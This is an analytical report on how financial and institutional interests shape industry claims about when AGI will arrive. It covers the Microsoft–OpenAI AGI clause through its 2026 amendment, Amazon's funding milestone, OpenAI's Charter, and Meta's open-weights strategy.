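# Commercial and institutional incentives behind industry skepticism of near-term AGI

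## The charge of self-interest, made against both sides

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. People in the AI industry disagree about when it will arrive, and each person's estimate is called a *timeline*. A short timeline puts AGI within a few years, and a long one puts it a decade or more away. Several leaders of the biggest AI companies have short timelines. Other insiders doubt that AGI is near. This report calls them skeptics, whatever they think of AI's usefulness or dangers.

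Each side accuses the other of making claims for financial gain. The familiar accusation is that executives predict AGI soon to sell shares. Skeptics face the charge less often, but a distant AGI is also worth money to some companies, such as one whose contract changes when AGI arrives or one that has fallen behind its rivals. Having an interest in a claim, meaning that the speaker or their employer expects to gain or lose if people believe it, does not make the claim false, but it does give listeners a reason to ask how the speaker came to make it.

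Some of the disagreement comes from the term "AGI" itself. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, follows the journalist Brian Merchant in dating the term to 1997, when it was used to distinguish such systems from "expert systems", programs that applied rules within one narrow field. OpenAI and others revived it in the 2010s, and people now use it for different levels of capability. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and expects one within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the term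 because its meaning varies. In the first post of a Substack newsletter, she prefers "human-level AI" because it is obviously vague and people naturally ask "human-level at what?"

### Four claims that people run together

Skepticism about AGI comes in at least four versions. One is skepticism about method, the belief that large language models (LLMs) will not reach AGI alone. LLMs learn mainly by predicting text and underlie ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Someone can doubt that LLMs are enough and still expect AGI in five years by another route. If investors share that doubt, the people who gain are those seeking funding for another route.

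A second claim is that AGI is far off, whatever method is used. This suits a company that would lose rights or payments once AGI arrived. It also suits a software vendor whose customers might otherwise hesitate to sign a five-year license, and a firm that cannot match the leaders' spending and does not want its investors to worry about the gap.

Another claim is that "AGI" is an empty concept. Strictly speaking, this conflicts with the claim that AGI is far off, because nobody can say how far off an undefined event is. Calling the concept empty is useful to sellers of AI as ordinary business software, and to anyone in a dispute over whether a system has crossed a threshold. But this criticism does not have to come from a skeptic. Toner accepts that the term confuses people, and adds that questions about definitions should not become a way to deny the trend toward more capable systems.

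Finally, some skeptics hold that the dangers are overstated. They can still expect AGI next year, because it could arrive soon and be harmless. This view benefits a different group, including companies that release open weights (a model's trained parameters, which anyone can then run or modify), chip makers facing export limits, and developers who expect safety rules to cost them money.

The differences between skeptical claims matter because the same person can gain financially from one and lose from another. The founder of a start-up building an alternative to LLMs gains if investors think LLMs won't lead to AGI, but loses if they think AGI is forty years away whatever the approach, because few funds wait that long. Calling such a founder "a skeptic with a financial interest" leaves out which of these beliefs the founder benefits from.

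All four claims also have to fit what AI can do as of December 2026, which is much more than it could do two years earlier. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. In November mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. Performance is uneven, though. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents, working unaided, complete 46% of the research tasks they are given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on questions that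 people find easy. The best five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, and most of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

This record affects the four claims differently. Anyone who says that LLMs *alone* will fall short now has to say what "alone" excludes, since the systems that proved these theorems work in teams, use tools and check their answers. Someone who expects AGI to take a long time can still point to the systems' uneven abilities. The complaint that the concept of AGI is empty is arguably somewhat stronger, because a machine that settles century-old conjectures but misreads a picture is hard to classify under any definition.

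### The case against executives who predict AGI soon

The critics' argument starts with a company that spends more than it earns, and so needs investors to value it for what it will become. Almost any valuation looks defensible if AGI is a few years off and this company may build it, because it could then gain a share of most of the world's paid work. If AGI is thirty years off, the same company is a fast-growing software business with alarming costs.

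The forecast of near-term AGI also helps companies hire. AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, so a forecast that raises the share price also raises the value of a job offer, and many researchers want to be present when AGI is built. The forecast also helps justify spending on computing, which companies must commit to years before the revenue appears and which makes sense only if much more capable models are coming. Critics also point to regulation. If AGI is near and dangerous, governments may require licenses, audits and security measures. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company that had just raised $100 billion would hardly notice, while a small competitor might have to close. An executive who asks for such rules may therefore be asking for protection from rivals.

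The sums at stake are very large. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The round closed on March 31 at $122 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion, according to OpenAI (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. By November the valuation had risen by nearly half, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), which reported a further $11 billion of investment.

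Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went public in November 2026. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83, roughly 956 million of them from the company and the rest from existing shareholders, according to Ortutay's Associated Press report, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The sale raised a record $81 billion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion by the figures in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Leases and other deals oblige Anthropic to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it within twelve months, so the sale covers about 9% of its commitments. Ortutay also notes that Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules and will probably run through its cash quickly if it cannot raise more. Its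 leaders will therefore need investors to keep expecting something very big.

OpenAI's valuation may not depend on investors expecting AGI. The company's announcement of its $122 billion round never mentions AGI. Instead, OpenAI makes a commercial case: $2 billion of revenue a month, more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and a cycle in which more computing produces better models, better products and then more revenue. The $852 billion valuation is about 35 times annual revenue at that rate, so investors were paying for growth that had not happened yet. AGI could produce that growth, but so could very wide adoption of ordinary AI products, and a person could invest because they expect the second without believing in the first. What executives tell investors in private may differ from what the company publishes.

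The AI Now Institute makes the broadest version of the critique in a 2025 chapter. It describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so large and vague that it takes priority over everything else. In the institute's account, companies use the promise of AGI to attract investment and then to keep money flowing into data and computing power, which a handful of firms already control. The race to build AGI seems to have its own momentum, which gives governments an excuse not to address the harms of existing systems. Workers, nurses and scientists lose standing to people who are experts in AI but not in the fields it is supposed to transform. Even the weaknesses of current models are dismissed, because AGI will by definition be something new that does not share them.

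On this view, warnings of catastrophe are part of the same sales effort. Saying that a product could threaten humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. It also encourages people to conclude that the United States must get there before China, which means more support for American AI companies. The institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a precedent. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the program, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, and it failed to meet its own goals.

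The chapter is better on who benefits than on what executives have said. It claims they constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away", yet the shortest forecast cited in its own notes is two years, and Hassabis's is five to ten. Part of its case is also out of date. The institute dismissed FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, as a narrow test of closed questions. Since then, AI has solved the benchmark's hardest tier and moved on to problems whose answers nobody knew. A few companies still profit from the expectation of AGI, and the sums have, if anything, grown. But it is harder now than in 2025 for the institute to treat that expectation as mostly speculation.

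### What the accused can answer

They can first point to chronology. In its founding statement of December 2015, which the AI Now Institute quotes, OpenAI was already writing about how much human-level AI might benefit or damage society. It was then a nonprofit, seven years away from releasing ChatGPT. Toner likewise recalls people arguing for short timelines before ChatGPT existed. People who said the same thing when it brought them little money are not obviously saying it now for the money. This is a good answer to the charge that executives invented the forecast for investors, but a weaker one to the charge that they exaggerate it, since someone who sincerely believes AGI will arrive at some point this century can still say "two years" when a funding round is open.

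Another answer is that talk of catastrophe makes poor advertising, and Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic, agrees. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. Ortutay lists growing public hostility to AI and a possible regulatory crackdown among the worries surrounding Anthropic's share sale. In the same month, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing the most advanced models. Their complaint cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). Still, the share sale broke the record. Warnings may frighten the public and some customers while impressing investors.

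Some people also lose something by speaking out. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, two months before the share sale, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. This is hard to read as marketing for Anthropic. Resignations show that some staff sincerely believe AI could be powerful and dangerous. They are weaker evidence of what the executives who stay believe, and a person who leaves can gain attention and a new career from the warning.

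### The same accusation in reverse

In 2019, before most of this money arrived, the researcher Jessica Taylor made the hype critique in "The AI Timelines Scam", an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay begins with an organization that expected AGI within about twenty years and kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would speed up AGI. A colleague of Taylor's admired this as a lie nobody could disprove.

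The essay then describes several pressures toward short timelines. One is that optimists raise more money. Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that the Human Brain Project would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union gave the project €1.3 billion, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. Fear of a rival also raises money. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of 1982 alarmed the United States into starting its own large AI program, an episode the AI Now Institute later used as its precedent. Taylor also argues that the field punishes its critics. Researchers shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he wrote a skeptical paper in 1965. When the psychologist Gary Marcus criticized deep learning, prominent researchers asked what he proposed instead. If critics must offer their own solution, only optimists remain in the conversation, because each solution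 is another reason to expect AGI soon. Taylor ends with a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

Taylor blamed motivated reasoning that these people hide from themselves, and did not claim that most of them were consciously lying. The writer Scott Alexander replied in the comments that "scam" and "lie" are the wrong words for an honest report of biased reasoning. Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but noted that most of the advocates of short timelines in Alexander's own circle worked at nonprofits. Alexander's main objection was that Taylor could have written an "equally compelling essay" to prove a bias toward long timelines. If a diligent critic can assemble such a list of pressures whichever way the field leans, the list is no evidence of which way it leans. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they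 would feel uncomfortable stating.

Taylor answered that no equally compelling essay was possible without lying, and that a court does not refuse to hear one side because the other side could also argue. The second point is fair, within limits. The first was weakened when other commenters began to offer arguments for the missing essay. Long timelines were the respectable view among researchers, one wrote, while short ones sounded like hype. Those who remembered the "AI winters", the periods when funding collapsed after inflated promises, had good reason to fear another. Public statements by Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio at the time all put AGI far away. Another commenter described what may be the most comfortable position, that AGI is unrealistic or very distant but practical applications of narrow AI will be profound. Researchers who say this keep their importance and funding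 without having to address the dangers.

That last remark is the general charge against the skeptics. The charge doesn't require a conspiracy, or anyone to doubt AI's commercial value. It also fits some people who later became known for the opposite view. In December 2018, VentureBeat ran a headline in which Hinton and Hassabis said AGI was nowhere close. Hassabis was then running a Google-owned laboratory whose declared aim was AGI, so he already had a motive to talk it up. Something else must explain at least part of the shift from "nowhere close" to "two to three years", and progress in the technology is the obvious candidate.

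Developments since the essay have also given more support than Taylor expected to the claims it called a scam. One participant returned to the thread six years later and said that the boosters of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right about the direction, because people were underrating AI. The executives' ten-year forecast runs to 2029. Taylor could be right about every pressure the essay describes and still be wrong about the technology.

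### How an interest turns into a statement

People argued over the word "scam" because self-interest can influence what people say in more than one way, and only one of those ways involves saying something they do not believe.

*Shading* is saying something more convenient than what one believes. For example, in 1992 American computer scientists privately told The New York Times that some of their colleagues had perhaps overstated the scope and threat of Japan's Fifth Generation project to get more research money from the government. A skeptic can shade just as easily. An executive who privately thinks AGI may be five years away might tell a corporate customer that it is a generation away in order to sell a long contract. Internal messages or testimony can expose shading, because people who shade say different things in public than they say to colleagues.

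A speaker with a *motivated belief* sincerely believes the claim, partly because it is convenient, so there is no gap between what they say and what they believe. A researcher who has spent twenty years on an alternative to language models may see each chatbot mistake as proof of a basic flaw and each success as memorization. A researcher whose savings are in Anthropic shares may make the opposite errors, treating every success as a step toward AGI and every mistake as something the next model will fix. The sign of motivated belief is demanding much more of unwelcome evidence than of welcome evidence. Outsiders can sometimes see this, but the speaker usually cannot.

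*Selection* happens before anyone speaks, when employers, investors and boards choose people who already hold the convenient view. Those people may have reached it honestly. Many neuroscientists in 2009 would have been cautious about simulating a brain, but the European money went to a project whose founder had promised a simulation in ten years. Similarly, a company that sells AI as a dependable office tool will tend to promote a chief scientist who regards talk of AGI as a distraction. Selection can explain why executives who held their views before the money arrived now control so much of it, because investors chose them for those views. Selection doesn't impair any one person's reasoning, but it makes the people with a public platform an unrepresentative sample of those who have thought about the question.

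## Contracts that turn on whether AGI has arrived

For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose money if OpenAI built AGI. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside investor and based its Copilot products on OpenAI's models. The contract between the two companies contained an *AGI clause*, which changes rights or payments once someone declares or verifies that AGI has arrived. Most interests in the timing of AGI are hard to measure because nobody knows how much of a share price depends on expectations about it. An AGI clause ties specific losses to one decision, so an outsider can estimate what that decision is worth to each side.

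The companies rewrote the clause several times, and Microsoft had much more to lose in some years than in others.

### 2019: OpenAI's board decides

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of capital for computing but did not want to become a product company, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. The deal, which did not cover AGI, made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them.

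The contract stayed private until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, and Sam Altman, its chief executive. The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI had used nearly the same words in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles.

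This definition is hard to apply because "most" work could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of what employers pay for. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* (2026) asks whether anyone could measure this before companies were using the system, and what would happen if legal or ethical worries slowed its use. The column compares the clause to early catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pay investors to take on the risk of a hurricane or flood. Vague wording in one bond led to a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane. Payouts on newer bonds depend on something anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a named place, but OpenAI and Microsoft had no such measurement.

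Under OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, OpenAI's own nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, as Fortune (2024) explained in May of that year. Any system the board judged to be AGI was excluded from Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms, according to the OpenAI policy that Fortune (2024) quoted in July. On that wording, Microsoft would have kept its rights to older models, but these would soon have been worth much less because customers would have wanted the new system.

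OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, since it could then keep the new system or sell it to Microsoft's rivals, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. But OpenAI also had reasons to wait, because it relied on Microsoft's computers and on its funding, which eventually came to $13 billion. Microsoft could also go to court. Windows Central reported in 2025 that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration and could accuse OpenAI of bad faith for making one.

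### 2023: a hundred billion dollars of profit

In 2023 Microsoft committed another $10 billion to OpenAI, and the companies agreed on a financial test for the contract's "sufficient AGI". OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Information, a technology news site, revealed the test in December 2024, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary.

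OpenAI had capped its investors' returns. Under the new test, Microsoft would lose the technology only once it could earn enough to pay Microsoft its full capped return. That removed much of the risk for Microsoft as an investor, but not as a company that sold products based on OpenAI's models.

The test also put AGI a long way off. Windows Central's *A leaked document suggests OpenAI will hit AGI* compared the $100 billion with OpenAI's prospects of losing up to $44 billion before its first profit in 2029. But the test required the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI could have tried to meet it early by building a very capable model in 2027 and forecasting $100 billion in profits. WIRED reported in 2025, however, that Microsoft had to approve any claim to have met the profit test.

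WIRED also described the board's older power as a separate provision that remained in force, whereas The Information's account suggests that the profit test had replaced it. WIRED's version fits the companies' behavior in 2025 better, because Microsoft is unlikely to have fought so hard over a declaration it could veto.

The profit test has little to do with intelligence. A system that did most jobs better than people could fail it if competition had pushed the system's price close to cost, while a much less capable system could pass if it had no competitors. So a Microsoft executive who said in 2024 that AGI was far away might have been right under the contract's definition but wrong under the ordinary one. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more locked into the partnership than Microsoft was, partly because OpenAI could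 not shop around for computing power.

### October 2025: a panel of experts

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional corporation. Microsoft withheld it to get the AGI clause removed, according to The Decoder, based on a report in The Information. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* described the talks as acrimonious.

The companies settled on October 28, 2025, and OpenAI (2025) published the main terms. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it. Once the panel did, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to offering access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then too, or by 2030 at the latest. Microsoft would also stop earning a share of OpenAI's revenue,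 although the payments already due would be spread over a longer period.

Microsoft would keep its license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. Until then, Microsoft no longer faced the worst outcome under the 2019 contract, in which OpenAI built AGI and Microsoft could not use it. Microsoft also received about 27% of the new corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A declaration that AGI had arrived would even help Microsoft slightly, because it would lift limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology, though these limits were far above what the leading models of the time required.

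OpenAI still stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, but it could no longer secure one on its own. It is unclear how the panel would have decided. The Decoder criticized the companies for not publishing the panel's criteria or members. It noted in the same article that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, about two months before signing a contract that depended on it.

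### What three years were worth

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft receives more money if the panel verifies AGI later. According to the Reuters column, OpenAI pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. Suppose OpenAI earns a steady $50 billion a year, so that Microsoft receives $10 billion a year. Verification at the start of 2028 rather than the end of 2030 would cost Microsoft three years of payments, or $30 billion.

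But Microsoft also owned 27% of OpenAI, which would keep the money. If OpenAI's value rose by the full $30 billion, Microsoft's stake would gain $8.1 billion, leaving a net loss of $21.9 billion. Microsoft would break even if the news of AGI raised OpenAI's value by a further $81 billion. That is about 16% of the $500 billion valuation implied by Microsoft's $135 billion stake, and would be a small reaction to the arrival of AGI. The example leaves out the exclusive rights, whose loss could have cost Microsoft more than the payments.

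Microsoft also earns money from OpenAI as a supplier. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reported that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a month in the spring of 2026, and a 20% share of a year's revenue at that rate is $4.8 billion. Most of the rest presumably came from computing. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, which it will need only if its models keep improving and people keep paying for them.

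Microsoft therefore had good reason to want OpenAI's models to improve as quickly as possible, provided that nobody with the authority to do so called one of them AGI. This gave it more reason to argue that AGI is an empty or badly defined concept than to argue that powerful AI is far off.

### April 2026: the payments no longer depend on AGI

In February 2026, on the day OpenAI announced Amazon's investment, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later the companies amended the contract again. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its license until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops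 paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

Under these terms, Microsoft in the worked example receives the same payments whether AGI arrives in 2028, in 2030 or never. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company, both took the new wording to mean that the AGI clause had ended. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which under the previous terms would have ended when AGI was verified. The unpublished text could still make those rights depend on AGI, but the effect would be small, since they were to end by 2030 anyway.

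On the published terms, then, neither company has gained or lost contractual payments from a declaration of AGI since April 27, 2026.

### The paper that OpenAI did not publish

The clause may also have affected what OpenAI was willing to say. In July 2024 the company was using a five-level scale of progress toward AGI, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organization, and said it was on the verge of the second level. Fortune pointed out that this was convenient, because it suggested the company was neither falling behind nor rushing ahead.

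WIRED reported in June 2025 that OpenAI researchers had written a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which the company never released. According to WIRED's sources, people at OpenAI cited the Microsoft contract as a reason not to publish it. OpenAI denied holding the ideas back to protect the partnership. It described the document as an early attempt to classify stages of progress and said it was not a scientific research paper.

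The sources were anonymous, and companies drop papers for many reasons, but the reported motive would have made sense. OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI under a vague definition, which left it room to interpret. If OpenAI had published a detailed scale, Microsoft could have cited it in court to argue that the new system was only at level three. The contract gave OpenAI a reason to avoid saying precisely how far along it was, which is different from a reason to say that AGI was near.

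### What Nadella and Suleyman said, and when

If the clause influenced Microsoft's leaders, their statements should have changed as its terms changed. The best-known statement comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In February 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, grew tenfold (*Satya Nadella – Microsoft's AGI Plan & Quantum Breakthrough*). Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was economic growth, and that the industry was getting ahead of itself with "all this AGI hype". He said that the industry claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%.

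The Reuters column reports Nadella as saying that AGI itself would be benchmark hacking, but the transcript shows that he was objecting to people who announce that they have reached it. At the time, such an announcement by OpenAI's board could have ended some of Microsoft's rights, so the remark closely fits Microsoft's interest. The proposed replacement standard, 10% growth, also fits that interest, because it would require roughly $10 trillion of extra output a year, by Patel's arithmetic. AI could do most office work better than people and still not meet this standard for years, until companies had reorganized themselves around it.

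OpenAI had the opposite incentive, and Altman's remarks were consistent with it. By the end of 2024 he had suggested that AGI was achievable on existing hardware and would pass with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central. In late 2025 he said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had not really noticed. Each chief executive preferred the definition that suited their company. Yet OpenAI made no formal declaration, even though a verified one would have freed it from paying a fifth of its revenue to Microsoft. The panel might have refused to verify a declaration, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to avoid a fight with Microsoft, its largest shareholder.

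Nadella's view could also come from running Microsoft. After three decades of selling software to large organizations, he could easily think this way without any AGI clause. In the same interview, he argued that corporate customers always insist on several suppliers, that companies take a long time to change how they work, and that supply has to match demand. When Patel asked why, if 10% growth was possible, Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion, Nadella said that the company had taken risks on supply but had to keep checking them against actual revenue.

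Nadella's later statements support that explanation, at least weakly. In a second interview, in November 2025, Patel asked about AI companies' projections of $100 billion in revenue by 2027 or 2028. Nadella replied that there were all kinds of incentives in the market and that companies trying to raise money would produce such numbers. By then, the AGI clause's worst terms for Microsoft had been removed, and Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI, a stake whose value did not benefit from doubts about OpenAI's projections. Nadella still did not become an enthusiast, even though the contract gave Microsoft less reason for skepticism. This is not a clean test, because Microsoft's revenue share depended on AGI until April 2026.

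Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and was another of DeepMind's founders, did change his forecasts. In December 2024 he told The Verge that AGI was not possible on the hardware then available but might be plausible within two to five hardware generations, or three to ten years at 18 to 24 months per generation. In November 2025, nine days after the new agreement, he announced a team at Microsoft to build "humanist superintelligence". In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would perform most professional tasks at a human level within 12 to 18 months.

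The dates only partly fit the idea that the contract change freed Suleyman to speak, as it seems to have done. When he made the February forecast, verification of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's revenue share, so if Microsoft's leaders had been protecting those payments, he should have waited until April. The right to pursue AGI explains the timing better. OpenAI listed it among the new provisions of October 2025, which implies that the earlier contract had restricted Microsoft. Executives have more reason to say that AGI is close when they are hiring researchers and asking for computing power to build it than when their company is not allowed to build it. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Microsoft had its own frontier models, meaning models among the most capable in existence.

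AI systems also became much more capable between December 2024 and February 2026, and many people with no stake in Microsoft shortened their timelines too. And Suleyman was answering a slightly different question. His 2024 estimate was about AGI, while his 2026 estimate was about professional work done at a computer, which leaves out nursing, plumbing and most of the physical economy.

Nadella and Suleyman worked for the same company under the same contract, but only one of them changed his stance. Their jobs could explain the difference, since Suleyman builds models and Nadella has to sell whatever models customers want, or they may simply disagree.

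### The doubts came before the contract

In internal emails from 2017 and 2018, Microsoft executives already doubted that AGI was imminent, before there was an AGI clause or any financial interest in it to protect. The history suggests that their skepticism initially influenced the contract. The interest explanation assumes the reverse, that executives said AGI was far away because Microsoft would lose money if it arrived.

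Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause when the companies negotiated it in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information. The executives traded away rights to something they did not expect to exist for something they wanted. The Reuters column likewise calls the clause "probably an easy concession". Microsoft's skepticism therefore helped produce a clause that gave the company an incentive to remain skeptical.

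This is good evidence that the contract did not create the doubts, but weaker evidence about why anyone still held them in 2025. Reasonable people who called AGI a fantasy in 2019 had a lot to reconsider after ChatGPT. Someone with billions of dollars at stake might have reconsidered more slowly than the evidence required, so a financial motive could have sustained doubts that began without one.

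Microsoft changed its conduct even where it kept the same language. In 2025 it held up OpenAI's restructuring to get rid of a clause that it had once accepted without much worry. A company's concessions in a contract are often better evidence of its beliefs than its interviews are, but this dispute can be interpreted in two ways. Microsoft may have come to think that AGI could arrive before 2030, or it may have thought that AGI was as distant as ever but that OpenAI's board might declare it anyway. Only the first interpretation conflicts with Nadella's remark about benchmark hacking, since someone who considers declarations of AGI meaningless would fear a board that can make one at will.

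### Amazon's hidden milestone

OpenAI's February 2026 deal with Amazon may contain a clause that works in the opposite direction, giving OpenAI money when it reaches a milestone. Amazon has to pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches that milestone, though it may buy the shares earlier. The milestone appears in regulatory filings as a "Mandatory Funding Event", GeekWire found, but its definition is redacted. Amazon has five business days to buy the shares once the event happens.

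The Verge and others guessed that the hidden event was AGI, and The Information reported that Amazon's money could depend on AGI or a public offering. Altman seemed to deny this when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that Amazon's deal has no AGI clause, and it may well be right. But Altman ruled out only deals that stop at AGI, and the hidden event would start a payment, so his statement is consistent with a payment triggered by AGI.

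If the event were AGI, OpenAI would have up to $35 billion to gain from declaring it before Amazon's obligation expires at the end of 2028. Amazon would have little reason to resist. The filing lists the commitment as $34,999,999,447.98 because the share price did not divide evenly into $35 billion, which suggests that Amazon would buy a fixed number of shares at a fixed price. If the shares were worth more than that by then, Amazon would be buying at a discount. It would overpay only if OpenAI's value had fallen, which is unlikely for a company that had just built AGI.

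According to the Reuters column, Altman told CNBC that he was avoiding deals that end at AGI because AGI had become a "near-term thing". Saying this to investors on television does OpenAI no harm, whether or not it is the real reason. A company that expects AGI within the life of its contracts would want them to continue afterward, but so would a company whose new partners had seen Microsoft's experience and refused to sign anything similar.

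### A promise to help a rival

The last case gives OpenAI itself a reason to doubt that AGI is near, if someone else is building it. Its 2018 Charter expresses a fear that the final stage of AGI development will become a race with no time for safety. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives a typical condition: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

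Five years later, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI still listed this promise, alongside the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

However, the promise gives OpenAI an incentive to deny that a careful rival is close to building AGI. An OpenAI executive who admitted that such a rival had a 51% chance of succeeding within two years would also be admitting that the condition had been met and that the company ought to stop competing. It is more convenient to believe that AGI is near for OpenAI but further off for everyone else, or that the rival's values are wrong. It is less clear how strong this incentive was. Microsoft could have sued over its clause, but the Charter specifies no judge or penalty, and no particular rival could have enforced it. Breaking the promise would mainly have damaged OpenAI's reputation, including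 among employees who had joined because of it.

OpenAI published new principles on April 26, 2026, the day before it announced the amended Microsoft contract. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) emphasizes spreading AI widely so that a small group does not end up with all the power. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, points out that the new document does not mention stepping aside for another project. It says OpenAI expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais connects the change to OpenAI's size and its competition with Anthropic and other rivals.

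Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has since given the 65% estimate for "Minimal AGI" before 2028, which is a better-than-even chance well within two years. Legg was not predicting that DeepMind would get there first, and "Minimal AGI" may be easier to reach than AGI as the Charter defines it. Even so, if the old promise still held, OpenAI would have to explain why such a forecast from a leading rival did not oblige it to start helping, and the easiest explanation would be that Legg is too optimistic.

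## Giving model weights away, and the interest in calling the danger small

Meta had an interest in the question because of how it distributed its models, though it had no known contract that depended on AGI. From 2023 to 2025 it trained a family of language models called Llama at great expense and then let others download the weights. This policy was easier to defend if AI was nowhere near becoming dangerous, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, often said that it was nowhere near.

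### What a company gains by giving a model away

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the business case in a July 2024 open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". The letter accompanied Llama 3.1, the largest model Meta had released.

Much of the case rests on *complements*, products that people use together, such as printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. In "Strategy Letter V" (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that smart companies therefore try to make their products' complements cheap. Microsoft grew rich partly because many manufacturers competed to sell inexpensive computers, nearly all of which needed Windows. Meta earns almost all its money from advertising and uses language models to improve the apps where the ads appear, so it gains if good models cost almost nothing, whoever makes them.

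Zuckerberg also did not want Meta to depend on another company for AI. He wrote that Apple's rules for iPhone apps had long limited what Meta could build. Llama could protect Meta from similar limits on its AI only if many others used it. Outside developers would then write tools for it, chip makers would tune their hardware to run it, and Meta would benefit without paying for the work. Meta had earlier published its data-center designs for others to use in the same way. Suppliers standardized on them, which Zuckerberg said saved Meta billions of dollars.

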